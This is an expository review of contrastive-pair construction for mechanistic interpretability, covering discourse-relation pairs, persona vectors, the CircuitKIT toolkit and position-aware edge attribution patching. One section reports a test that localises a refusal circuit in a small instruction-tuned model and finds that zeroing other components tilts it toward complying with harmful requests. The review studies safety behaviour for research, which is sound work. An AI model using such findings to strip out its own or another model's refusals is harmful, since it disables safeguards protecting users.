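The check also tested only whether the new completion fits the new connective, not whether each completion stops fitting when the connectives are swapped. A pair needs both, and one of the printed pairs lacks the second. Its first argument is "yep saturday 's looking promising", the original connective is "and", and the original completion is "saturday evening good for me too". For "because", GPT-4o-mini wrote "the weather forecast predicts sunshine". That clause follows "and" just as well, and the original completion is tolerable after "because".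 A pair like this has no clearly wrong answer, so its logit difference doesn't measure whether GPT-2 has identified the relation.

### What else differs between the two completions

In every pair, a person wrote one completion and GPT-4o-mini wrote the other. Miao and Kan note that the machine-written completions seldom use rare words and tend to have simple sentences, which they accept because they wanted the relations to be obvious. They tried to match length, but only loosely. In a pair about Colombian drug cartels, the human-written completion has 20 words and the machine-written one has 13. In five of the 12 printed pairs, the machine-written completion ends with a full stop, but none of the human-written ones do. Both prompt templates list the human-written completion first.

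None of this distinguishes the two prompts, since both contain the same options, but it could still give GPT-2 a shortcut. Within the pairs for one relation, the human-written completion is always correct after the original connective, and the machine-written one is always correct after the five replacements. GPT-2 could learn to associate "however" with the first option, or with the more elaborate one, regardless of meaning.

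Mixing relations weakens the association between each connective and the kind of completion it calls for, because "however" is the original connective for one PDTB relation and a replacement for ten others. But "and", "in short" and "while" never appear as replacements. If all 13 relations were equally common, a model that could identify the original completion would answer 70 per cent of the prompts correctly using only the kind of completion each connective usually calls for.

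GPT-2 could have learned this shortcut during fine-tuning. It often gave irrelevant answers at first, so Miao and Kan fine-tuned it on half of the PDTB pairs and kept the rest for the circuit work. It then answered 80 per cent correctly. The shortcut can't explain all of this accuracy, because it would give 50 per cent or less on six of the 13 relations, and the reported accuracy is around 80 per cent for most of them. Conjunction, signalled by "and", scored above 90 per cent. Miao and Kan attribute this to conjunction being the default relation and easy to model. But "and" can precede almost anything, which should make the choice harder, so a learned association between "and" and the original completions is at least as good an explanation.

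An earlier version of the model, trained only on the format of the task, preferred the machine-written completion by 0.61 logits after the original connective and by 2.01 after the counterfactual one. This is a fixed preference of 1.31 logits, which the connective shifted by only 0.70 in either direction. The model's accuracy was 46 per cent on the original prompts and 58 per cent on the counterfactual ones. Miao and Kan take the difference as a sign that the new completions are valid and easy to interpret, but a fixed preference would produce it even if the completions were poor. After fine-tuning, the correct answer led by 7.07 logits on the original prompts and by 6.59 on the counterfactual ones, so the fixed preference had shrunk to 0.24 and now favoured the original completion.

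The best control for machine style is a set of 65 completions that Miao wrote by hand, five for each PDTB relation. The circuits behaved similarly on these and on GPT-4o-mini's completions, recovering the full model's performance after about 100 patched connections on both sets. They are therefore unlikely to respond mainly to GPT-4o-mini's phrasing. They could still rely on the order of the options or the association between connectives and original completions, which this control can't test because both sets share them.

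The instruction to use negation could also let a model pair "but" with whichever option contains "not", without working out how the events are related. Miao and Kan find that the circuits for most relations overlap considerably with a circuit for negation. Some of that overlap may come from their instructions to GPT-4o-mini.

### Circuit sizes, faithfulness and transfer

For each PDTB relation, Miao and Kan kept the 1,000 highest-ranked connections. About 200 were enough for an average faithfulness of roughly 90 per cent. They also merged the circuits into broader ones, with between 200 and 568 connections for each of four classes of relation and 137 for all relations together. Fewer than 200 randomly chosen connections achieved almost nothing, and random connections began to help only after 1,000.

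They define faithfulness as the logit difference with the circuit patched in, divided by the full model's logit difference on the clean prompt. Unlike O'Neill and Bui's formula, this one doesn't subtract the starting point, so given the average logit differences above, the score would start at about −6.59 / 7.07, or −93 per cent. A score of 90 per cent then corresponds to about 95 per cent on the recovery scale.

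The same conversion makes one of Miao and Kan's baselines look much stronger. The indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues found using sentences about Mary and John, levelled off at around 50 per cent, or about 74 per cent on the recovery scale. Miao and Kan take the remaining gap as evidence of skills specific to discourse. The baseline probably does well because of the task's format, in which GPT-2 has to copy the start of one of two listed options, much as it copies one of two names. GPT-2 copies in both runs, but it copies something different in each, so comparing the runs doesn't cancel out the copying.

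To test transfer, Miao and Kan applied the PDTB circuits to the other three sources, using a table that maps each scheme's relations onto PDTB's. With about 200 connections, the PDTB circuits did nearly as well as circuits found directly on each source. They did worst on the board-game chat, reaching only 50 per cent faithfulness at 100 connections. Some of the failures involved interjections such as "yay!!!!!" and clauses without a subject, which are rare in newspapers.

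Miao and Kan suggest that language models may have a shared representation of discourse relations. The transfer results are consistent with this, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the new completions for all four sources under the same instructions, and the same fine-tuned GPT-2 processed them in the same prompt format. A circuit that relied on a regularity in the corpus would transfer just as well. Circuits for different PDTB relations also shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections, which means much of each circuit isn't specific to its relation.

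### Restricting the answer to one word

In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) avoid open-ended completions by making every answer either "able" or "unable". In one prompt, the model has to fill the blank in "He slept well last night, yet he was ____ to run this morning". Replacing "yet" with "so" changes the answer from "unable" to "able" and leaves every other word the same.

They wrote a few such pairs by hand and had ChatGPT-4o produce more on the same pattern, with equal word counts on both sides. This gave 130 items for training probes, which are small classifiers that test what information the activations contain, and 30 test items that they checked themselves. Unlike Miao and Kan, they patched only examples that the model answered correctly.

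Their design also includes two kinds of verb, so a model can't succeed by using the connective alone. In "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team", "so" is followed by "unable" because breaking rules is a reason for exclusion. Sentences with the other kind of verb follow the usual pattern, in which "so" is followed by "able".

Because the sentence continues after the connective, Bhattacharyya and Wein could patch at the connective and at the last token separately. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, patching at the connective changed the answer in the early to middle layers. At the last token, the answer flipped at around layer 15. Miao and Kan's prompts end at the connective, so they can't show this shift from the connective to the last token. However, Bhattacharyya and Wein's task is much narrower, with two relations and two possible answers.

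### Prompts written from a description of a trait

Researchers who study a model's character often start with only the name of a trait or role, and no sentence to edit. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) worked with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to list 275 roles, such as editor and jester. Claude then wrote five system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) for each role. The researchers also generated 240 questions to use with every role, including "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"

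Each model answered every question with every system prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 for all 275 roles. GPT-4.1-mini labelled each response as fully, somewhat or not playing the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group and kept a role only if either of the other groups had at least ten responses. For comparison, they collected another 1,200 responses with neutral instructions or none. They later repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles.

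*Persona Matters* (2026) pairs an instruction that encourages a trait with one that elicits its opposite. Each direction has five versions of the instruction, and both directions use the same 20 questions. GPT-4.1-mini scores the responses, which are kept only if they score at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. Both studies adapt the persona vectors method of Chen and colleagues (2025).

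These filters check that a response shows the trait, but not that the two sides of a pair match in length, vocabulary or grammar, and the two sides usually don't. In an invented example, the two answers to the question about taking credit might be "Parasites, all of them" and "I would first ask what happened and whether it was deliberate", whose words don't correspond one to one.

### Why an average tolerates this and patching does not

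Both studies reduce each response to a single vector by averaging its activations over all its tokens. *Persona Matters* then computes the vector for a trait as a difference of means:

v = (1/n₊) Σ a⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ a⁻

Here *a⁺* is the activation averaged over the tokens of a response that shows the trait, *a⁻* is the same average for a response that shows the opposite, and *n₊* and *n₋* are the numbers of such responses. Averaging makes responses of different lengths comparable. Suppose one number in the activation takes the values 4, 6 and 5 over a three-token response that shows the trait, and 1, 2, 3 and 2 over a four-token response that shows the opposite. The averages are 5 and 2, so the difference is 3.

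The formula doesn't pair individual responses either, so if the judge rejects one response, its opposite can stay in the set. Random differences in wording average out, but consistent ones remain, as they do in a set of confounded pairs. If hostile answers were always shorter, for example, the vector would partly represent brevity.

Activation patching puts specific values into a specific run, so it can't average these differences away first. If one response has four tokens and the other has three, the fourth token has no counterpart. The third tokens can be exchanged, but one may be a noun and the other a verb. The patch would then carry over grammar and word identity along with the trait, and could disrupt the surrounding text. Repeating this over thousands of responses would give an average of disrupted runs.

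The difference of means gives a direction in a layer's activations. Lu and colleagues added such a direction to the activations while a model was responding, which changed how readily the model took on other characters. The direction therefore influences behaviour, but the experiment doesn't identify which attention heads and MLP layers produce the direction.

One position, the last token of the prompt, does have a counterpart. *Persona Matters* also computes a version of its vectors from that token, before the model has written anything. Both prompts put the same question after their different instructions, so a researcher could patch there, much as Bhattacharyya and Wein did at their token. The result would show which layers hold information about the trait by the end of the prompt. Tracing how that information got there from the instructions would still require matching two instructions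 that differ in wording and often in length.

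## Software that builds and checks the pairs: CircuitKIT

Many tasks already exist as tables, with a question in one column and its answer in another. Software can use rules to build contrastive pairs from such a table and check whether the two prompts line up, which is much harder with two free-form persona instructions. CircuitKIT, a Python library from Lexsi Labs, builds and checks pairs this way. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present it in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* as a toolkit for finding circuits, evaluating them and using them to change a model, for example by removing components that matter little. They call constructing well-formed pairs "the practical bottleneck" that has kept circuit discovery mostly to a few standard tasks.

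### From a table to pairs

The user supplies a table and writes templates whose placeholders name its columns. In one of the paper's examples, the clean prompt is "The capital of {country} is" and the clean answer is "{capital}". To make pairs, the user adds a second prompt and answer that use other columns. A row containing France, Paris, Japan and Tokyo could give "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". CircuitKIT fills in the templates row by row, splits the text into tokens, compares the lengths of the two prompts and passes the pairs to a discovery algorithm.

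Wang and colleagues filled their Mary and John templates in much the same way, but from lists restricted to one-token words. CircuitKIT accepts whatever the columns contain. A row with Burkina Faso produces a longer prompt than a row with France, so the software has to detect and handle the difference in length.

The user still decides what to compare. Pairing a prompt about France with one about Japan isolates the components that handle the country, while pairing "The capital of France is" with "The currency of France is" isolates those that handle the kind of fact requested. CircuitKIT can build either set equally easily.

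Another function handles datasets from Hugging Face, a site that hosts public models and data, without the templates. It guesses the type of dataset from the columns, such as questions with answers, multiple-choice questions or texts to classify, and assigns the columns accordingly.

### Writing the missing corrupted prompt

If the table has no column for the corrupted prompt, CircuitKIT can create the corrupted prompt by editing the clean one. It has ten editing rules, five of which users can select by name in a task file. Three of those five should change the answer, and the other two should leave it unchanged. The examples below are invented.

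Entity swap uses spaCy, an open-source library for analysing text, to find a named person, place or similar item, then replaces it with another of the same type. For example, "The capital of France is" might become "The capital of Japan is". The edit fails if the answer doesn't depend on the replaced name. In "Anna told Tom that the capital of France is", replacing Tom with Peter leaves the answer as "Paris".

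The rule also contains no geographical facts, so the new answer, "Tokyo", has to come from somewhere else. The task file has an optional field for it, but the paper doesn't explain what happens when the field is empty. Using CircuitKIT's alternative metric, the KL divergence, is one way to avoid the problem, because it compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token and so doesn't need a specified new answer.

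Token swap replaces one content word with another that has the same part of speech and is a single token for the model under study. For example, "The film was wonderful" could become "The film was terrible". But "French" is also an adjective, so the part-of-speech rule also allows "The film was French", which isn't a judgment of quality.

Role swap uses a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, to exchange subject and object. "The dog chased the cat" becomes "The cat chased the dog". Both sentences contain the same words, so vocabulary can't explain the effect. But many sentences don't produce a useful pair. "The chef tasted the soup" becomes nonsense, so patching partly measures how the model responds to nonsense. "Anna married Tom" and "Tom married Anna" describe the same event, so the answer to most questions about it stays the same.

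The paraphrase rule rewords a prompt without changing the answer, as in "France has as its capital". The distractor rule adds an irrelevant sentence, as in "It rained on Tuesday. The capital of France is". Both rules are for testing a finished circuit, whose score should hardly change when only the wording changes. If the score falls from 2.0 to 1.9, CircuitKIT reports a ratio of 0.95 and a relative drop of 0.05.

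Neither rule is suitable for finding a circuit, because both prompts would have the same answer. CircuitKIT's loader checks for such pairs and logs a warning if it finds one, or stops with an error in a stricter mode.

### Rules compared with free writing

The three swaps label parts of a sentence and then replace or rearrange them. spaCy's labels come from trained models and can be wrong, but no language model writes the new text. Seth and colleagues don't say how the paraphrase rule rewords the text.

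Editing by rule has advantages for patching. Everything outside the edited words stays identical, so a casual film review can't become a formal one. The two prompts usually have the same length, and anyone can trace an edit to the rule that made it.

The rules ignore meaning. They can't write "the canteen is closed" to follow "Bob is hungry, but", as GPT-4o-mini did for Miao and Kan, because that requires knowing what would contrast with being hungry. The entity swap also can't change a request with no named entity. A language model can handle both cases, but the researcher then has to check its edits for unrequested changes in length, register and detail.

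Researchers who control the whole prompt can avoid much of this trouble. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses sequences of five tokens, a target token, ten other tokens, and then the first five again. The repetition should lead the model to predict the target. The corrupted version replaces the five repeated tokens with five others from the same frequency band, so the length stays the same and a difference in token frequency can't explain the result. But these sequences aren't ordinary language, and the method works only because the behaviour under study doesn't depend on meaning.

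### The checks before discovery

CircuitKIT can grade a dataset before running the search. In the paper's example, one command examines up to 128 records of a history test with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. It returns a green, yellow or red verdict, suggests a fix for each problem and lists the discovery algorithms that suit the data. Green means the data passed the configured checks, yellow means the results may be noisy, and red means the dataset is unsuitable.

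The paper counts eight core checks but names only seven, which are the first seven rows of the table below. The last two rows are optional checks on synthesised pairs. The paper describes each check in a few words, so each invented example follows the most natural reading of its description.

| Check | A faulty case that it catches | A faulty case that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal token count | "The capital of France is" with "The capital of Burkina Faso is" | "The capital of France is" with "The currency of Japan is", which changes two things |
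| Single-token answers | "New York" with "New Orleans" | "The capital of Australia is" with the wrong answer "Sydney" |
| Model accuracy | A question about Bhutan in a set that the model mostly gets wrong | The same question, also answered wrongly, in a set that the model mostly gets right |
| Logit-difference signal | Tom replaced with Peter in the sentence about France | A hostile, informal review with a favourable, formal one |
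| Class balance | A set in which 95 of 100 answers are "No" | A balanced set in which every "Yes" question is polite and every "No" question is rude |
| Duplicates | The France and Japan pair entered twice | Fifty pairs with identical wording and different countries |
| Length promised by the editing rule | A token swap that puts in a two-token word | "The film was wonderful" with "The film was French" |
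| Label consistency | "Wonderful" changed to "superb", with the new review labelled negative | A review that the model now calls negative but readers still find favourable |
| Semantic shift | "The capital of France is" with "My bicycle needs new tyres" | "I loved this film" with "We hated this film" |

The semantic-shift check compares vectors that a separate model computes for the two prompts. Its threshold is hard to set because an edit that changes the answer also has to change the meaning somewhat. A strict threshold would reject good pairs, and a loose one would accept edits that change the subject.

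The last pair in the table could pass all nine checks. The prompts have the same number of words, the answers "positive" and "negative" can each be one token, and any competent model will get both right by a wide margin. But the speaker changes along with the sentiment, so a set of such pairs would be confounded. To catch this, someone would have to list the properties that should stay constant for each task.

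The optional checks also take extra work to use. A user who only names an editing rule in the task file gets the warning about unchanged answers and the length comparison. To check labels and meaning, the user must build the editing pipeline in code and attach the checks. For the whole dataset, the pipeline then reports how much the edits changed the model's behaviour, how consistent the labels were and how far the meaning shifted.

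The paper gives no thresholds for the three colours and doesn't test whether green datasets lead to better circuits than yellow ones. The verdict is therefore most useful for ruling out data that can't work, such as questions the model can't answer.

### Discarding, padding or regenerating unequal pairs

CircuitKIT has three ways to handle a pair whose prompts differ in length. By default it discards the pair. It can also add neutral tokens to the question part of the corrupted prompt, or leave the pair unchanged. The last option isn't realistic for attribution patching, which compares the two prompts position by position.

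Padding keeps the row but adds another difference between the prompts. Suppose the clean prompt contains "How do I pick an old lock?" and the corrupted one "How do I bake bread?". Adding two neutral tokens after "bread" aligns the ends of the questions, but "old" then lines up with a filler token that occurs in only one of the prompts. As described, padding also works only when the corrupted prompt is the shorter one. Seth and colleagues prefer to discard pairs of unequal length because padding them would introduce a spurious difference into the scores.

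Equal length is a weaker condition than token matching. "How do I pick a lock?" and "Write a poem about the rain." have the same number of words and could easily have the same number of tokens. The filter would then keep them, and patching would swap "pick" with "about". Templates usually prevent this because their fixed words keep the positions aligned, but a template that consists only of "{question}" has no fixed words.

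When software generates the examples, it can replace a discarded pair with a new one. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a program to create reasoning problems, corrupts each one and keeps the pair only if both prompts have the same structure. To get 1,000 pairs, it makes up to 10,000 attempts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) avoids rejections by using a small edit for each of its four tasks that removes the relevant cue without changing the token count. CircuitKIT's users usually can't do either, because they bring a fixed table whose rows define the behaviour they want to study.

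### A test on harmful and benign requests

Seth and colleagues tested the whole process on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, using a 334-row table that comes with the library. Each row holds a benign request, a harmful request and yes-or-no answers. The harmful request served as the clean prompt, with the answer "No", and the benign request as the corrupted prompt, with the answer "Yes". They measured the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes".

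The table already contained both requests, so this tested the templates and the length filter but not the rules that synthesise a missing prompt.

The filter kept 265 rows and discarded 69. Using the remaining pairs, attribution patching with integrated gradients (a version that averages the gradient over several points between the two runs) selected 256 of the model's 364 components. The circuit is this large because the setting used throughout the paper keeps 70 per cent of the components.

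With the other 108 components set to their values from the benign request, the circuit preserved about 85 per cent of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and benign requests (a score of 0.854). On the original measure, it scored 1.71 times as high as a random selection of the same size.

The second test zeroed the 108 components instead, and the score fell to −2.61, on a scale where the full model scores 1 on harmful requests and 0 on benign ones. On harmful requests, the isolated circuit favoured "Yes" over "No" by 1.55 logits.

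### Why the two scores disagree

The two tests give the components outside the circuit different values. Values from a benign request are ordinary for this model and preserve everything the two prompts share, including the grammar of a question and the expectation of a yes-or-no answer. Zeros remove this shared information. A contrastive pair is designed to cancel shared processing out of the comparison, so the selected components need not include it, and the circuit may stop working without it.

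The scores are therefore compatible. The circuit contains most of what distinguishes a harmful request from a benign one but can't produce a refusal alone. Seth and colleagues similarly conclude that localising a safety behaviour is different from preserving it when the model is modified. The scores also differed on the indirect-object task, where six models all had patching scores above 0.91 but ablation scores ranging from 0.24 to 1.00.

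The paper also says that the isolated circuit "prefers to comply", which is a strong conclusion to draw from a difference between two tokens. Setting components to zero could raise "Yes" relative to "No" on every prompt, harmful or not. Running the isolated circuit on the benign requests would show whether this happened, but that isn't among the six conditions the paper reports.

The published figures raise a further doubt about the pairs themselves. Let *h* be the full model's average score on harmful requests and *b* its average on benign ones. If the ablation score is a ratio of averages, as the paper's formula implies, then

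−2.61 = (−1.55 − b) / (h − b)

If the model favoured "Yes" on benign requests, *b* is negative and *h − b* must be less than 1.55 / 2.61 = 0.59 logits, which is a very small gap for a recovery score to divide by. If the gap was larger than that, *b* is positive, so the model favoured "No" on benign requests too.

A positive *b* is more likely, because the paper reports a ratio to the random selections only when their score is positive, and it places that score near the benign level. If so, the pairs changed how strongly the model favoured "No" without changing its answer. Patching can still measure that difference, but the difference is weaker evidence of a circuit for refusal.

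The run also used a single random seed. On two standard tasks, the same algorithm ran with three seeds, each drawing a different sample of the data. The resulting circuits overlapped by 80 to 92 per cent, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two random selections of 70 per cent of the components would overlap by about 54 per cent. The overlap was not measured for the refusal circuit, so nobody knows how much 0.854 or −2.61 would change with another sample.

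The number of examples is also a problem. By default, the paper uses 256 pairs to find a circuit and 256 to evaluate it, and it gives no other numbers for this test. Only 265 pairs are available, so at those sizes at least 247 would have to be used for both. The patching score may therefore partly reflect how well the circuit fits the pairs used to find it.

### Unconfirmed value on safety data

Seth and colleagues also rescored the refusal circuit on edited prompts. The drop was 0.00 after paraphrasing and 0.05 after the role swap, while the length check rejected the edits that added or removed tokens. The 0.00 could mean that the circuit is robust or that the paraphrase rule changed very little, especially as most rewordings alter the token count and would have failed the check. The paper doesn't report how many prompts changed.

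The paper warns that the editing rules may find nothing to change in safety-relevant prompts or prompts for instruction-tuned models, and recommends that users supply their own corrupted prompts in these cases. It leaves to future work whether synthesised pairs carry a meaningful signal on AdvBench (a set of harmful instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and StereoSet (a test of stereotyped associations). It also doesn't report finding a circuit from synthesised pairs on any other dataset, so the rules remain largely untested for their main purpose, finding circuits.

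### Whether losing a fifth of the rows biases the result

The filter removed 69 of 334 rows, or 21 per cent. Tokenisers split rare words into more pieces than common ones, so pairs with unequal token counts are likely to contain more technical terms, unusual names and foreign words. Removing them may therefore bias the results as well as make them less precise.

The filter could change the subject matter of a set of harmful requests. If 67 of the 334 rows concerned drugs and chemicals, and the filter removed 40 of these and 29 of the others, the share of such requests would fall from 20 to 10 per cent. The circuit would then mostly describe how the model refuses everyday requests, though it would still be called a "refusal circuit".

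The patching score can't show this bias, because it covers only rows that passed the same filter. By a rough calculation that counts every pair equally, the average would fall from 0.854 to about 0.68 if the circuit recovered nothing on the 69 missing pairs, and rise to 0.88 if it recovered everything on them. A circuit found from all the rows might also contain different components. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) includes a case in which a circuit found on one pair failed on another, where the probability difference was 0.12 in the full model but −0.22 in the circuit.

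Seth and colleagues don't compare the discarded rows with the kept ones. This would be easy to do, since the full model can answer every prompt, even one whose partner has a different length. The loss would be less worrying if accuracy, logit difference and topic were similar in both groups. The filter also depends on the tokeniser, so two models given the same table can end up with different rows. A fair comparison of their circuits would use only the rows kept for both models.

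Filters can remove far more than a fifth of the data. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of the mistakes language models make with balanced parentheses, filtered its counterfactual prompts and had none left for some combinations of model and task. It relaxed the filter for those combinations, so their prompts met a lower standard than the rest.

### Algorithms that need only clean prompts

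CircuitKIT also includes two algorithms that work without corrupted prompts. IBCircuit attaches an adjustable weight to each component and trains the weights to minimise

L = α·L(task) + β·L(IB)

The first term grows when the model gets worse at the task, and the second pushes the weights towards using fewer components. The constants α and β set the balance between the two. CD-T, a form of contextual decomposition, needs no training. It splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen component and a part that doesn't, carries both through the later layers, and measures how much of the first part reaches the prediction.

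IBCircuit could use all 334 rows of the table of requests. Its circuit gave the correct answer a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model. The high score is partly expected, because IBCircuit trains its weights to keep performance high on clean prompts. If the clean prompts were all harmful requests, as the set-up implies, a circuit that answered "No" to everything would also score well.

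The results on the indirect-object task show more clearly what is lost without the contrast. Seth and colleagues compared each algorithm's 15 highest-scoring components in GPT-2 small with 15 attention heads from the published circuit. Attribution patching with integrated gradients found nine of those heads, IBCircuit found five, and CD-T found none. Yet CD-T's circuit scored 0.89 in the patching test and 1.00 in the ablation test.

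CD-T's top 15 components included all 12 of GPT-2 small's MLP layers, as expected of a method with no second prompt to cancel out general processing, although the paper doesn't test that explanation. The comparison also favours algorithms that use pairs, because Wang and colleagues used contrasting prompts to identify the published heads. Clean-only algorithms are a reasonable choice when no sensible counterfactual exists, but they identify the broader set of components that the model needs to do the task at all.

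### The cited work on synthetic templates

Seth and colleagues inaccurately describe the closest related work, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* by Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), as generating synthetic templates for attribution patching, and contrast it with their own use of existing data. In that paper, a language model divides existing prompts into labelled spans, such as the subject of a sentence or the first two digits of a year. The result is a schema, an ordered list of labels that applies to every prompt in the dataset, and the method produces no new prompts.

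To make a schema, the language model drafts three versions from different samples of the dataset and merges them. The software accepts the merged version if it fits at least 80 per cent of the sampled prompts, and otherwise starts again. The language model then assigns every token in the dataset to a span. Haklay and colleagues count a run as successful only if at least 90 per cent of the prompts have every token in exactly one span and the spans in the right order. They set this minimum to keep the filtered data close to the original. CircuitKIT's refusal test kept 79 per cent of its rows, so it would not have met the minimum.

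The schemas were also judged by how faithful the resulting circuits were. When the language model had information on which tokens most affected the model under study, its schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those from schemas written by people. The prompts came from existing tasks. The indirect-object task used the familiar counterfactuals with three unrelated names, and the years task used the familiar ones with a first year ending in 01.

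## Pairs of unequal length and spans marked by a language model

By default, CircuitKIT discards pairs whose prompts differ in length. Haklay and colleagues keep prompts of different lengths in one dataset and use a language model to mark which parts of each prompt play the same role. This solves only part of the problem that unequal lengths cause.

### One name, three tokens

Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the corrupted prompt replaces "Mary" with "Siobhan". If a hypothetical tokeniser splits "Siobhan" into "Si", "ob" and "han" but uses one token for each of the other words and the comma, the clean prompt has 14 tokens and the corrupted one has 16.

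| Position | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When | When |
| 2 | Mary | Si |
| 3 | and | ob |
| 4 | John | han |
| 5 | went | and |
| 6 | to | John |
| 10 | John | store |
| 14 | to | a |
| 15 | (none) | drink |
| 16 | (none) | to |

Of the 14 positions that exist in both prompts, 12 now hold unrelated words. At position 10, for example, attribution patching subtracts the activation at "store" from the one at "John".

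Suppose one number in an activation is 2 at every verb and 0 elsewhere. Both prompts contain the same verbs, so if the tokens were aligned, the difference would be zero at every position. Here it is +2 at position 5, where "went" is paired with "and", and −2 at position 7, where "the" is paired with "went". The same happens around "gave". The gradients at these positions differ, so the errors may not cancel. A component that tracks verbs could therefore score highly even though no verb changed.

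Ordinary activation patching fails as well. The model makes its prediction for the corrupted prompt at position 16, but the last clean activation is at position 14. Copying that activation to position 14 of the corrupted prompt overwrites the activation for "a" and leaves the final position without a replacement.

### Padding, cutting and averaging

Adding two filler tokens at the start of the clean prompt aligns everything after the name, including the final "to". But the fillers then line up with "When" and "Si", "When" with "ob", and "Mary" with "han". Putting the fillers after "Mary" aligns the opening but interrupts the sentence with text that appears in only one prompt, much as CircuitKIT's padding does.

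Cutting the corrupted prompt to 14 tokens removes information that the task needs. Without its last two tokens, the prompt ends in "gave a", so the next word should be an object instead of a name. Cutting the first two tokens instead removes "Si", the first piece of the name the model is supposed to produce.

The indirect-object circuit relies on the repetition of "John", but averaging over all positions, as the persona studies did, would merge the first "John" with the second.

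Many automatic methods score each connection between components separately at each position, then add these scores into one score for the whole prompt. Haklay and colleagues describe two ways this distorts the ranking. Scores with opposite signs can cancel. In their illustration, a connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0, so it ranks below connections with totals of 4 and 2. A connection can also rank too high because it has small effects at many positions. For example, one that scores 1.5 at each of two positions ranks above one that scores 2 at a single position.

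They measured both effects on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For cancellation, they compared a ranking based on absolute scores, which can't cancel, with one that added signed scores within each prompt. The two lists of the top 1 per cent of connections differed by 17.1 per cent, while lists made with one method from different subsets of the data differed by 3.9 per cent. For overestimation, they compared the summed absolute scores with each connection's largest score at any one position, and found a difference of 17.5 per cent, against 3.6 per cent between subsets. The ranking therefore depends on how one combines positions, but these comparisons don't show which ranking is right.

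In a check on repeated token sequences, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that 64 to 74 per cent of the attribution, depending on the model, fell at the position where the model makes its prediction. The paper notes that signed scores can cancel across positions and leaves position-aware circuit discovery to future work.

### Scoring connections between positions

Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), treats each attention head and MLP layer as a separate component at every position. For the indirect-object prompts in their main results, this gives an average of about 593,000 possible connections in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

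Connections within one position get the usual attribution patching score. Connections between positions run through attention heads and need a further step. A head computes a query at its own position, and a key and a value at that position and each earlier one. The match between the query and a key determines how much attention the head pays to that position, and the head's output combines the values in proportion to the attention they receive. PEAP replaces one query, key or value with its counterpart from the corrupted run, recalculates the head's output and estimates the effect as

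score ≈ (z* − z) · ∂m/∂z

Here *z* is the head's original output, *z** is its output after the replacement, and *m* is the metric. The gradient comes from the clean run.

Suppose a head at the final "to" gives 0.6 of its attention to "Mary", where the value is 2, and 0.4 to other words, whose values average 0.5. Its output is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4. Replacing the value at "Mary" with a corrupted value of 0 lowers the output to 0.2. With a gradient of 1.5, the score is (0.2 − 1.4) × 1.5 = −1.8.

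Replacing the key instead changes how much the head attends to each word. If attention to "Mary" falls to 0.2 and the other words receive the remaining 0.8, the output is 0.8 and the score is −0.9. The two scores separate the effect of what the head copies from the effect of where it attends.

The software builds a circuit starting from the model's output at the last position. At each step, it considers the connections that lead into components already in the circuit and adds the one with the largest absolute score. When the circuit reaches the chosen size, the software removes any component with no path back to the input.

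### From tokens to spans

Researchers average these scores over many prompts, which makes sense only if each position has the same role in every prompt. The years task, Greater-Than, meets this condition because all its prompts come from one template and have the same number of tokens. The indirect-object task doesn't meet it, because the role of a given position varies across its 15 templates.

A dataset schema removes this restriction by dividing every prompt into the same ordered list of spans. The table below applies Haklay and colleagues' human-written schema for the indirect-object task to the familiar sentence and to a longer, invented one.

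| Span | Familiar prompt | Invented prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | When | Yesterday, when |
| Indirect object | Mary | Si, ob, han |
| "and" | and | and |
| Giver, first mention | John | Tom |
| Next word | went | walked |
| Rest of the first action | to the store, | back to the old office, |
| Giver, second mention | John | Tom |
| Second action | gave a drink | handed a book |
| Final word | to | to |

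The score of a connection between two spans is the sum of the scores of all the token-level connections it covers, averaged over the dataset:

g(span connection) = (1/N) Σ over prompts Σ g(token connection)

Suppose a head carries information from the indirect object to the final word. In the familiar prompt, the one connection from "Mary" scores 0.9. In the invented prompt, the connections from "Si", "ob" and "han" score 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, which add up to 0.7. The span connection's score is the average of the two prompts, (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8.

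The sum keeps the signs of the scores, so they can still cancel inside a span. A schema therefore helps only if its boundaries separate tokens the model treats differently. To evaluate a circuit, the software converts each span connection back into all its token connections, so long spans also make a circuit larger.

The spans must come in the same order in every prompt. The indirect object is the first name in half of the indirect-object prompts and the second name in the other half, so Haklay and colleagues wrote a separate schema for each half and treated the halves as two datasets. A single schema for both would have to put the two names in the same span, which would mix their signals.

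### How the language model writes and applies a schema

For the reported results, Haklay and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to draft, merge and apply the schemas:

1. Claude writes each of the three drafts from five prompts, giving every span a name, a description and examples, and then merges the drafts.
2. Claude tests the merged schema on the same 15 prompts. If the result breaks a rule, the software points out the error and asks again, up to three times, before it counts the prompt against the 80 per cent minimum.
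3. Claude labels the whole dataset, one prompt at a time. The software drops any prompt with a missing, misplaced or broken-up span, and the run succeeds if at least 90 per cent of the prompts remain.

Haklay and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times for each combination of task, model and method. In their published figures, 28 of the 42 runs produced valid labels for at least 90 per cent of the prompts, and every combination had at least one successful run. The worst run produced valid labels for only 48.1 per cent. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B didn't meet the thresholds. All three models are older, so current ones may well fail less often.

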